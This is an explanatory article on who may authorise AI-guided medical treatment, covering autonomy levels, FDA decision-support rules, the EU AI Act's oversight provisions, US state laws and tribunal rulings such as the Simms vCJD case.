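# Who decides when an AI-guided treatment protocol may be used: clinicians, tribunals and regulators

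## What an AI-guided protocol is and who can permit its use

An AI-guided protocol is a course of diagnosis or treatment in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system chooses the steps or carries them out. The system may pick a drug, set a dose, order the next test or renew a prescription. Most earlier medical AI did one narrow job, such as marking a suspicious patch on a scan. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 557 studies of systems that take several steps towards a clinical goal, such as retrieving a patient's records, running other software on an image and revising the plan when a result comes back. Most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small panels of experts, and little comes from routine patient care.

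It is hard to say who may permit such a protocol, partly because medical law treats licensing people to practise medicine separately from authorising products for sale. A system that selects a treatment does a licensed person's work but is legally a product. In the American state of Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions in a pilot. Dr Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania described this as "giving something that is not human a medical license" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). State officials reject that description. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page presents the pilot as a change in how one rule applies to one product, with a licensed physician's name on every refill.

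### How much the system controls

At the lowest degree of control, the system advises. A clinician reads its output, decides independently and writes the order. Robeznieks gives the example of rules-based algorithms that help physicians choose a patient's cancer treatment, in *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices*.

An AI system with more control prepares the action, and a clinician approves it before it takes effect. Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026. A physician reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

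"Autonomous operation" means that a system's decisions take effect without a clinician's prior approval. Automated insulin delivery has worked this way for years. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it without a clinician approving each adjustment, though many users still have to enter their meals. It is debatable whether every such algorithm counts as AI, but the question of who can permit its use is much the same either way.

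The same software can move between these arrangements. Nolla's system is due to start sending prescriptions by itself after its first 100 patients, with a physician looking at them weekly after they are sent. So a permission has to specify both the software and how people will use it.

The word "autonomous" has a different sense in American medical billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US clinicians use to describe their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, applies the word to any software that interprets data and reaches a conclusion without a clinician taking part, even if the conclusion is only a recommendation. It distinguishes three levels. Level I software makes a recommendation that a clinician must accept or reject. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens, for example by raising an alert.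 Level III software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

Level II is a form of autonomous operation, because treatment goes ahead unless the clinician vetoes it. It is easily mistaken for clinician approval, since the clinician may be looking at the same screen in both cases. But if the clinician leaves the desk, the treatment still goes ahead under a veto rule, whereas an approval rule would prevent it.

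### Whom a permission covers

Case-by-case authorisation permits the use of a protocol on one named patient only. General authorisation permits the use of a system on every patient within its intended use, meaning the condition, patients, users and setting that the regulator has specified. An intermediate kind permits supervised use on a limited group, such as the patients in a trial or pilot. Utah's agreements are of this intermediate kind. Each covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited period, and the Utah Office of AI Policy states that an agreement is not an endorsement of the product.

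People often confuse these permissions. A headline that a state has "approved" an AI prescriber may describe a one-year pilot. Permission to use a protocol on one patient does not extend to the next, even if it saved the first patient and the next one's family asks for it. A regulator's authorisation of software for adults with one disease does not cover its use on a child, and even within the intended use, someone still has to judge whether it suits the individual patient.

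### Treatment, research and off-label prescribing

Which body a clinician must ask for permission depends more on the clinician's purpose in using the protocol than on how new it is. The *Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US national commission, is the source of the usual distinction between treatment and research. The commission counted an intervention as practice, or treatment, when its sole purpose is to help an individual patient and it has a reasonable expectation of success. Research is designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge, usually under a formal plan with an objective and fixed procedures.

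Treatment does not become research just because it is new. The commission thought a clinician could depart a long way from accepted practice and still be treating a patient, but it wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early. Its general rule was that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed.

Suppose an AI system proposes an unusual combination of two approved drugs for a patient whose illness has not responded to the standard ones. A doctor who agrees and prescribes the combination to help that patient is providing treatment. If the doctor then decides to give the same combination to the next 20 such patients on a fixed schedule and compare the results, that is research, and an ethics committee should review the plan before it starts.

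Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model", and AI systems do not fit it easily. A developer may collect the outcome of every treatment to improve the next version of the software, so each patient receives treatment and supplies data for general use at the same time. Under a strict reading, the commission's rule could require review of much ordinary use.

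Off-label prescribing means giving a drug for a disease, by a route or at a dose that the regulator has not approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells patients in *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* that clinicians generally may do this when they judge it medically appropriate. It also warns that it has not found the drug safe and effective for the unapproved use. Clinicians have this freedom because the FDA regulates drugs but has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*. Off-label use is common and accounts for more than half of cancer drug use. Many other countries give prescribers similar freedom under their own rules.

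If an AI system suggests an approved drug for an unapproved use and a clinician agrees, the clinician can prescribe it without asking a regulator. A regulator may not have reviewed the software either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software that makes recommendations to a health professional and lets that professional independently check the basis for them. A treatment can therefore reach a patient when no regulator has examined either the software or that use of the drug, leaving the clinician's judgement as the main safeguard.

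The freedom to prescribe off-label applies only to licensed prescribers, however, so it does not cover an AI system that acts alone. It also does not cover a drug that no regulator has approved for any purpose. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, distinguishes off-label use from investigational use, which counts as research.

### What each body may permit or forbid

The treating clinician may choose among lawful treatments, including off-label uses, for a patient who agrees, and may follow or ignore an AI system's advice. That choice does not determine how a colleague's patients are treated. Clinicians in the United States cannot hand prescribing over to software, because state and federal laws limit it to licensed professionals, as Perrone notes.

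A hospital committee decides which drugs the hospital's pharmacy stocks, which software may connect to its patients' records and what checks that software needs. Its rules can be stricter than the law, but it cannot permit anything illegal. The Belmont commission also expected medical practice committees to insist that a major innovation become part of a formal research project.

An ethics committee reviews a study before it begins and may approve it, require changes or refuse it. In the United States, an ethics committee that oversees research is called an institutional review board (IRB). Some ethics committees also consider unproven treatment for a single patient. Approval of a study applies only to that study and does not allow a product to be marketed.

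A professional licensing board decides who may practise, and it can discipline or remove practitioners who fall below the standard. Its authority is over people, so its power over a company's software depends on what the legislature has granted. HealthDay reported that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic pilot, but the state continued it and removed two drugs from the list.

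A medicines and device regulator decides whether a company may sell a drug or device for a stated use, and it can later restrict or withdraw that permission. The FDA sorts devices by risk and sets stricter requirements before sale for riskier ones. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most after the maker showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. None appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service. Regulators do not normally rule on an individual patient's treatment, except when a clinician seeks access to a product they have not yet approved.

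A court or tribunal can make a binding decision to permit or refuse a treatment for a particular person, typically when that person cannot decide or when relatives and doctors disagree. England's Court of Protection, for example, rules on the treatment of adults who cannot decide for themselves. Courts act only when someone brings a case, and they are reluctant to order a doctor to give treatment that the doctor thinks wrong.

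### Capacity and consent

All of these bodies work alongside the patient, whose say depends on decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand a choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. Capacity can vary with the decision, so someone may be able to decide about an acne cream but unable, on the same day, to weigh the risks of brain surgery. It can also come and go with illness, which is why the Belmont commission wanted any finding of incapacity to be open to periodic review. When a patient lacks capacity, a parent, guardian, proxy or court decides, depending on the patient's age and local law.

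Consent is a patient's agreement to treatment, or a volunteer's agreement to take part in research. In the HHS report, the commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The person needs to have the relevant facts, understand them and agree without undue pressure. For research, the facts generally include the procedure and its purpose, the risks and hoped-for benefits, any alternative treatments, and the chance to ask questions and to withdraw.

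How much to disclose is less settled. One medical standard is to disclose whatever practitioners commonly tell their patients. The commission thought this inadequate for research, because research takes place where no common understanding yet exists. AI-guided treatment seems to raise the same difficulty even when it is not research, since practitioners have little established custom on whether to tell patients that an AI system chose the drug, or that no clinician will look at the choice before it takes effect. A reasonable patient might well want to know both.

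A patient's consent does not replace the other permissions, such as the prescriber's licence or the device's authorisation. But if an adult with capacity refuses a treatment, it normally cannot be given to them, even if a regulator or hospital has allowed its use.

### Where the disagreement lies

Several bodies already have some power over an AI-guided protocol, so the dispute is about whose permission should be decisive. Some people think a licensed clinician should approve every decision before it reaches a patient. Others want a tribunal or an ethics committee to decide case by case whether the protocol may be used. A third group wants the regulator to authorise the system for a defined use, so that no one needs new permission for each patient within that use. Supporters of staged release want clinicians to check everything at first and less as results accumulate, as Utah plans to do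 in its prescription pilots.

Much of the argument depends on whether clinicians catch the system's errors, because their approval protects patients only if they do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is a reason to doubt that they will. Staged release also depends on clinicians catching errors, because it uses their early checks to judge when the system is ready for more independence.

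The views also differ on what evidence justifies extending a protocol from one patient to others. A tribunal can decide a single case without answering this question, but a regulator that authorises general use has to answer it. The views differ too on who reports harm, who can stop the protocol and who is liable. A doctor who approved a prescription is easy to identify. When a system has acted alone under a regulator's authorisation, responsibility may fall on the developer, the hospital or the supervising physician, and that choice affects who has a reason to look for harm.

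## The view that a clinician should approve every decision

On this view, an AI system may propose a treatment, but a licensed clinician must review and accept the proposal before anyone acts on it. Supporters can grant that software chooses the right drug or dose more often than clinicians do and still want a clinician to approve each decision, because a clinician may catch mistakes that the software would miss.

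### The case for the clinician

A clinician often knows things about a patient that the record does not contain. Suppose a woman has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets because they made her dizzy, but her record still lists them. Software that relies on the record would recommend a higher dose because her blood pressure is high. A doctor who asked how she was getting on with the tablets would probably choose a different drug. Chatbots can ask questions too, so this advantage is smaller than it used to be, but they cannot feel a swollen abdomen or notice that a patient is unsteady on her feet.

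The clinician can also depart from a rule that does not fit the patient. A guideline may set a blood pressure target that makes sense for most adults but would put a frail 85-year-old at risk of falling. Developers can write exceptions into software, but only if they foresee them or have enough similar cases in their data.

The law also gives clinicians a personal reason to read a recommendation before signing it. A clinician owes each patient a duty of care. The patient can sue if the care falls below the professional standard, and a licensing board can suspend the clinician. A patient can sometimes sue a software company as well, but no one at the company has taken on that patient's care.

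Finally, a software fault can affect every patient whose case triggers it. If clinicians approve each decision separately, they have more chances to notice the fault. Regular practice also keeps clinicians able to take over when the system fails. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, worries about clinicians losing that ability. In its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), it asks health organisations to provide refresher training and written procedures for working without the AI.

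### What the medical associations want

The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted that statement in Porto in October 2025, and it contains a strict version of the view. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician, not just any user, to "review and retain final authority over all AI outputs before they shape clinical care". Under the statement, the physician always keeps final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy, and patients should be able, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment.

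But the preamble to the same statement allows that AI "may perform independently" in specific, well-defined tasks, provided that humans remain accountable. This is hard to reconcile with the physician-in-the-loop definition, because if a physician reviews every output before it affects care, the system is not doing any clinical task independently. The WMA does not list these tasks, so even this demanding version of the view leaves some room for autonomous operation.

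Delegates to the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted new policies on AI at their annual meeting in June 2026. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* states that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* quotes one supporter who wanted decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". The AMA also wants regulations requiring any use of AI in health care to be physician-led.

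The AMA uses its firmest language about insurance, opposing "autonomous or semiautonomous" AI as a substitute for a physician's review in coverage decisions. For patient care, it wants AI to operate under physician oversight and within workflows that clinicians lead, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. Oversight is a weaker requirement than approval. A doctor who reads a sample of last week's AI prescriptions, after the patients have taken the drugs, could reasonably claim to be overseeing the system.

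Dr John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), responded to Utah's prescribing pilot in a newspaper article. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes him as asking for "meaningful oversight" and for rigorous evaluation before systems enter patient care. Someone who wanted a regulator to authorise the system could ask for the same things. In 2026, some AMA members proposed a resolution asking the association to draft a model law on AI. The resolution noted that Cicero, a policy group in Texas, had already drafted one for an "autonomous artificial intelligence provider".

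### How US device law relies on the clinician

US law already treats the clinician's judgement as a safeguard that can replace a regulator's review. The exemption for some decision-support software dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and it lets a company sell such software without asking the FDA. The software has to meet all four of the following criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

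1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

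The first two criteria concern the software's input data. Software that analyses a CT scan is a device, but software that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. Under these criteria, the image-reading software that made up much of earlier medical AI cannot be exempt. A language model that works from written notes and ordinary test results could meet both criteria.

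The third criterion exempts software only if it advises a professional, so software that advises patients or their carers directly is a device. One of the FDA's examples, cited in Innolitics' transcript *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is a program that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a person with diabetes. The FDA counts nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists as professionals if a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them, so the exemption does not require a physician, whereas the WMA does.

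The fourth criterion comes closest to the view that a clinician should approve every decision. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the company identify the intended users and patients, list the software's inputs and explain how to obtain them. The company should also explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, including which data it used and which groups of patients it left out of testing. Each recommendation should come with the relevant facts about the patient and a warning about any missing or corrupted data. A company may take another approach if it still lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation.

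Two of the FDA's examples in the Innolitics transcript are programs that fail. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, having learned from 100,000 cases at 10 clinical sites. It fails because the doctor cannot tell which items in the record it considered, which of them led to the recommendation, or whether the training cases resemble the doctor's own patients. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because it neither provides the full studies nor identifies the ones that best match the patient. A similar program for chemotherapy passes because it does both and explains its ranking.

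All of this concerns what the software is intended to let a professional do. The company has to supply the right information, but none of the four criteria requires anyone to check that a particular doctor read it. The FDA notes that the Secretary of Health and Human Services can still end the exemption for a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after giving notice and taking comments.

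### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for such substantial changes. The FDA reissued the document with a small correction on 29 January.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The previous version, from 2022, treated such software as a device. Lawyers disagree about how to describe the new position. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that such software "can be considered non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger think that it still fails the third criterion and that the FDA has merely chosen not to regulate it.

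The FDA's text supports Gonzalez and Newberger. Software that gives a specific treatment output still fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other requirements. An example is software that recommends one approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. For a company, the result today is much the same as if the software met the criterion, but the FDA could withdraw this policy more easily than Congress could change the statute.

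How a system presents its advice matters for the view that clinicians should decide. If it makes a single recommendation, the doctor may only have to accept or reject it, and accepting is usually quicker. A ranked list of four drugs requires the doctor to choose among them, even if the doctor usually takes the first.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. The agency distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt, and it expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent. Cooley points out that the agency cites only a 2004 paper published by an aeronautics institute. That is weak evidence for a rule about modern medicine, though newer experiments exist.

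The FDA made the same change for urgent decisions. In 2022 it treated urgency mainly as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. The 6 January version removed most of that language. The National Law Review described what remained as a possible oversight, and the correction of 29 January deleted two of the remaining references. The FDA now reasons that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger expect little practical effect, since this software was already a device. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking and blood tests can fall outside regulation, but software that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours is a device, as is software that raises an alarm for sepsis.

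US law accepts the clinician as the main safeguard only when the clinician has time to think. It requires regulatory oversight for faster decisions.

The FDA also relaxed what companies should disclose. They can now summarize the general method at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most relevant information first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or secret algorithms. Busy doctors are more likely to read a short summary than a long technical document, but a summary also gives them less to check.

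### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The rules do not yet apply to such devices. Article 14 divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which in medicine is usually a hospital or practice.

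The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

Article 14 then lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it is behaving oddly. The overseer must also be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. In any particular case, the overseer must be free not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A stop button or similar procedure must let the overseer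 halt the system in a safe state. For an insulin pump, a safe state might mean returning to a basic rate that a clinician set in advance, since giving no insulin at all would hardly be safe.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior nurse who understands that a dose is wrong but is not allowed to change it would lack the required authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

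Article 14 does not require a human to approve every decision, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. An overseer who can reverse a decision or stop the system may satisfy the article even if the system acts first. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, not for medical systems. Two people must generally verify a match by one of these identification systems before anyone acts on it.

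### State laws that keep the decision with a person

Few US states have needed a new law to stop AI from prescribing, because existing licensing laws already prevent it. Newer statutes address narrower problems and differ in how much they require of the professional.

Illinois has one of the strictest laws requiring clinicians to approve AI decisions. Its 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. AI may draft a treatment plan, but a licensed professional must review and approve it. The Act comes close to requiring a clinician's approval for every decision, but it applies only to therapy.

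California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. These requirements make it harder for an insurer to defend a decision that the reviewer signed without examining the case.

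Texas chose a more permissive rule in Senate Bill 1188, also from 2025. Practitioners acting within the scope of their licence may use AI to help with diagnosis, including for treatment recommendations. They must review the records that the AI creates, in line with the state medical board's standards, and tell patients about the use of AI. A practitioner could review these records without having approved the treatment before it started.

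### What a real review would involve

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a common diabetes drug, twice a day. Her latest blood test puts her estimated kidney filtration rate at 38, down from 62 a year ago. An AI system recommends cutting the dose to 500 mg twice a day. Prescribers commonly reduce metformin when the rate falls below 45, because the kidneys clear the drug from the body, so the recommendation looks sensible.

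Suppose the system is a language model, and it explains that the dose should be halved because her kidney function has fallen and the guideline advises a lower dose in this range. The table shows what her doctor would need to review the recommendation independently, and how far such an explanation helps.

| What the doctor needs | Does the model's explanation supply it? |
|---|---|
| The values used and their dates | Usually, and the doctor can check them against the record |
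| The rule applied, and its source | It may name a guideline, but the doctor has to open the guideline, since models sometimes misstate or invent sources |
| What is missing or doubtful | Only if the model flags it, for example by noting that the fall rests on one test |
| How well the system doses patients like her | No. This has to come from studies of the system |
| What actually produced the recommendation | Not reliably. The explanation is more generated text and may leave out what influenced the answer |
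| Facts outside the record | No. Someone has to ask the patient |

The last row changes the decision in this case. When the doctor telephones, the woman mentions that she had been vomiting for three days before the test. Dehydration can temporarily lower the filtration rate. The doctor tells her to stop the metformin until she has recovered and then repeats the test. Stopping is safer for now than taking a half dose, and the repeat test may spare her a permanent reduction she does not need.

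The doctor can check this recommendation against a public guideline and the patient's own results, so it matters less if the model's explanation is not a true account of how it reached its answer. Checking is harder when a system recommends a dose because of a pattern across thousands of records and no published rule leads to the same answer. The doctor can then check the dose only against general knowledge and the system's track record.

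The example also exposes a problem with the FDA's new policy on single recommendations, which applies when only one option is clinically appropriate. Halving the dose might have seemed the only appropriate option from the record alone, because finding the other one took a telephone call.

### Whether the check is real

The main objection to this view is that the clinician's approval may be nominal. A proper review of the metformin recommendation might take ten minutes, including the call. A doctor who approves 200 recommendations in a two-hour session has 36 seconds for each. If the system is nearly always right, reading closely will seem like a waste of time on most days, and the doctor may stop doing it. The signature would then give the patient little extra protection, and the doctor would take the blame for errors that no one could have caught at that speed.

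Supporters can reply that this is an argument for smaller workloads and better-designed software. That may be true, but smaller workloads cost money, and much of the appeal of AI-guided treatment is that it could save clinicians' time. There is also some tension in the World Medical Association's position. It wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to final decisions, which would help to show whether clinicians actually review the recommendations. It also wants strict limits on the use of data about clinicians, such as keystrokes and prescribing patterns, and would forbid employers to use this data to penalise anyone. Those limits protect doctors from surveillance, but they could make it harder to act when a doctor approves every recommendation without reading it.

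Settling the objection requires evidence on whether clinicians reject wrong recommendations much more often than right ones at the speed and workload of ordinary practice. Counting how often they override the system is not enough, because a low rate could mean either that the system is good or that clinicians are not checking its recommendations.

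## The view that a tribunal or ethics committee should authorise individual cases

On this view, a tribunal or an ethics committee should decide, one patient at a time, whether doctors may use an AI-guided protocol. A doctor can approve an AI recommendation in seconds without reading it. This is harder to do at a hearing, where someone has to make the case for treating a particular patient and other people can question it.

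The argument for having a tribunal or ethics committee authorise individual cases is most persuasive for patients who cannot consent and for treatments that most specialists do not yet support. Few people would want a hearing whenever software suggests a common antibiotic. Courts and legislatures developed the tests below for drugs and operations, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation.

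### The case for a hearing

When a patient lacks capacity, someone else has to accept the risk for them, and the people closest to the decision may all have reasons to say yes. Relatives may be desperate, the doctor may have helped to develop the protocol, and the company wants a success to report. An independent panel has no stake in the outcome and can ask why the patient should not have the standard treatment.

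A court normally judges a treatment by asking whether other responsible doctors would give it. That test is also of little help when hardly anyone has used the protocol, so the panel has to look at the evidence directly. It can ask the developer how the system performed on similar patients, hear a specialist who disagrees, appoint someone to speak for the patient and set conditions such as a maximum dose. If it publishes its reasons, other doctors can criticise them.

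It would be unfair, though simpler, to ban unproven treatment for anyone who cannot consent. A competent adult with a fatal illness may choose to try a risky treatment, and a ban would deny that chance to someone equally ill who cannot consent. AustLII's *Capacity to Consent to Research*, a chapter on Australian law, makes the same point about research that might benefit its participants.

### New South Wales: treatments without specialist support

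In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Guardianship Act 1987 leaves decisions about certain "special" treatments to a tribunal when the patient cannot consent. The *Guardianship (Amendment) Act 1993* defines these to include any new treatment that "has not yet gained the support of a substantial number" of the doctors or dentists who specialise in the area. This could apply to an unfamiliar AI-guided protocol.

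Only the Guardianship Division of the NSW Civil and Administrative Tribunal (NCAT), not a relative, can consent to such a treatment for a patient aged 16 or over. NCAT's *Special medical treatment guidelines* (2025) require the panel to find that no other treatment would be as appropriate for the patient and that this one is "manifestly" in the patient's best interests. The treatment must also comply with any relevant guidelines from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. Sterilisation and termination of pregnancy must instead be necessary to save the patient's life or prevent serious damage to their health.

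Each panel has a lawyer, a professional such as a doctor, and a member of the community. The members want to speak with the doctors and, where possible, with the patient. They ask whether anyone has explained the treatment to the patient and whether the patient has shown in any way that they want it. They may appoint a separate representative, usually a lawyer, who presents the patient's views but does not have to follow them. If the panel finds that the patient can consent after all, the patient decides, and the panel does not consider whether the treatment is appropriate.

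The rule is unclear when only the AI is new. Suppose a system chooses a standard antidepressant at a standard dose. Specialists support the drug, so on a narrow reading this is not a new treatment and a relative could consent. On a broader reading, the treatment includes choosing the drug and adjusting the dose, and few specialists may support leaving those decisions to software. The broader reading seems stronger when the system changes doses by itself, because doctors who support a drug usually assume that a clinician will monitor the patient.

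The tribunal's role is clearer for some psychiatric drugs. Regulations also classify a treatment as special when the dose, combination, number or duration of psychotropic drugs falls outside accepted use for the patient's condition. A doctor would need NCAT's consent to give such a combination to a patient without capacity, whether the doctor or software had proposed it.

The main weakness of the "substantial number" test is that it measures opinion. Many specialists could support a well-marketed system before anyone had run a good trial, and new patients would then lose the protection of a hearing.

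New South Wales treats trials separately. NSW Parliament's *Guardianship Amendment Act 1998* (1998) lets the tribunal approve a clinical trial that will include people who cannot consent. NCAT's *Clinical trials* (2016) lists what the panel must find:

- The drug or technique is intended to cure or alleviate a condition that the patients have.
- The trial involves no known substantial risk or, if treatments already exist, no materially greater risk than theirs.
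- Development has reached a stage at which it is safe and ethical to include patients who cannot consent.
- Taking part is in the best interests of patients with the condition, given the potential benefits and risks.
- An ethics committee has approved the trial, and it complies with the research council's guidelines.

NCAT will therefore not hear the application until the ethics committee has given its approval for every site. The word "known" could matter for AI, since a system that few people have tested may have no known substantial risks only because nobody has found them yet.

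On 24 April 2020, the NSW Civil and Administrative Tribunal (NCAT) approved a trial of the drug STC3141 for COVID-19 patients on ventilators (Tan, Goessler and Heaven, *NSW Tribunal approved trial to test drug on COVID-19 patients*), but the researchers still needed consent for each patient. Depending on the tribunal's order, this consent comes either from NCAT or from a "person responsible", who is the patient's guardian, partner, carer, or close relative or friend, in that order. A hospital that wanted to test an AI-guided protocol on unconscious patients would likewise need permission for both the study and each person in it.

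### England: the Simms case

In December 2002, the High Court in London heard the cases of two teenagers with variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease related to "mad cow disease". Jonathan Simms was 18, and a girl known as JA was 16. Both were bedridden and could not make decisions about treatment. Patients lived an average of 14 months after their first symptoms, and no drug was known to slow the disease. The parents wanted doctors to infuse the drug pentosan polysulphate (PPS) into their children's brains. Germany and the United States had licensed PPS for other conditions, but nobody had tried this treatment on a human.

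The evidence of benefit came from an as yet unpublished Japanese study of infected animals. Untreated mice died around day 52. Mice that received a medium dose from day 42 lived until about day 72, roughly 40% longer. Higher doses caused seizures in several dogs, and five of them died within a week.

In *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), also known as *Simms v Simms*, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, sitting in the England and Wales High Court, had to decide whether a proposed treatment would be lawful. She asked whether the patients had capacity, whether the treatment met the professional standard, whether it was in their best interests and whether the National Health Service (NHS) could carry it out.

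The professional standard comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 negligence case. A doctor meets it by acting in line with a responsible body of medical opinion, even if other doctors disagree. Applied strictly, it would rule out the first use of any new treatment. Butler-Sloss held that the test should not "inhibit medical progress" and noted that medicine would never have had penicillin or heart transplants if doctors had waited to satisfy it in full. She was satisfied that a neurosurgeon was prepared to operate, that a neurologist cautiously supported him and that responsible experts did not reject the research. These conditions are easy to meet, and the developer of a well-publicised AI system could probably find two respected specialists to support its use.

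The decision depended more on the best-interests test, which covered the patients' welfare and their families' views as well as the medical evidence. The surgeon put the risk of bleeding in the brain at no more than 5%, with effects that could range from a headache to death. The treatment offered a slight chance of improvement and some chance of slowing the disease or prolonging life. Butler-Sloss thought it reasonable to consider an experimental treatment when the disease was fatal, no alternative existed, and the treatment had some chance of benefit and no significant risk of increasing suffering. She also thought that patients who could not consent should not lose a chance they would probably have taken if they could. Both sets of parents testified that their children would have wanted to try it.

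The hearing corrected an important mistake. Everyone who had read the Japanese paper for the case had misunderstood when the mice became ill. Professor Will, who had founded the national unit that tracks the disease, believed that treatment had always begun before the mice had symptoms, and he advised against treating the teenagers in a written report. Dr Doh-ura, the study's author, then explained by video and telephone from Tokyo that the mice had shown abnormalities from about day 35. The mice treated from day 42 were therefore already ill, as the teenagers were. A committee that only read the papers might well have missed this.

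Will had already testified by the time Doh-ura was found. Butler-Sloss inferred that Will would have been less pessimistic if he had heard the explanation. She may have been right, since he had softened his view in the witness box, but it would have been better to ask him.

Her order declared the treatment lawful and in both patients' best interests, and directed that the named surgeon should treat JA. It contained no dose limit, stopping rule or end date. The surgeon's own plan supplied some of these safeguards. He intended to start at 3% of the higher dose used in the animals and raise it daily, with careful monitoring, until day 11.

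The judge could not make the hospital take part. Its clinical governance committee met on the day she gave judgment and declined to approve the treatment. She had said beforehand that it would be "an unbelievably cruel blow" to the families if the court approved the treatment and the hospital then refused to provide it, and she wanted hospitals in future to reach their own view before a court ruled. A hospital in Northern Ireland agreed to treat Simms, but it wanted approval from the Northern Ireland High Court because the English ruling had no force there.

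The Independent's *CJD case teenagers win right to 'unsafe' treatment* described the ruling as a precedent that opened the way for other vCJD patients. The ruling's reasoning could help those patients, but each still needed separate court permission. *Second vCJD patient to receive experimental treatment* (Dyer, 2003) reported that when doctors wanted to give the drug to an 18-year-old known as M the following October, they obtained a separate authorisation from the same judge.

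Simms's condition appeared to have stabilised after eight months. This could not show that the experts who had opposed the treatment were wrong, although The Independent's *Father's legal fight wins son time, but raises ethical issues* concluded that they were. Will had told the court that survival varied so much among vCJD patients that it would be hard to tell whether the drug had prolonged anyone's life. One good outcome also does not refute the critics' claim that the risk was unjustified on the evidence available at the time.

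### Victoria: a hearing even when the patient consents

The neighbouring Australian state of Victoria requires a hearing before neurosurgery for mental illness, even though the patient must be able to consent. The Victorian Department of Health's *Electroconvulsive treatment (ECT) and neurosurgery* (2023) explains that no guardian or parent may agree to the surgery for someone else, so a person who lacks capacity cannot have it.

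A psychiatrist applies to the state's Mental Health Tribunal, which has 30 business days to decide. The tribunal can approve the surgery only if it finds that the patient has personally given informed consent in writing and that the surgery will benefit the patient. To judge the benefit, it considers whether the surgery is likely to relieve the illness, what would probably happen without it, what alternatives are reasonably available, and what discomfort, risks and side effects to expect. It also considers the patient's views on the alternatives and risks.

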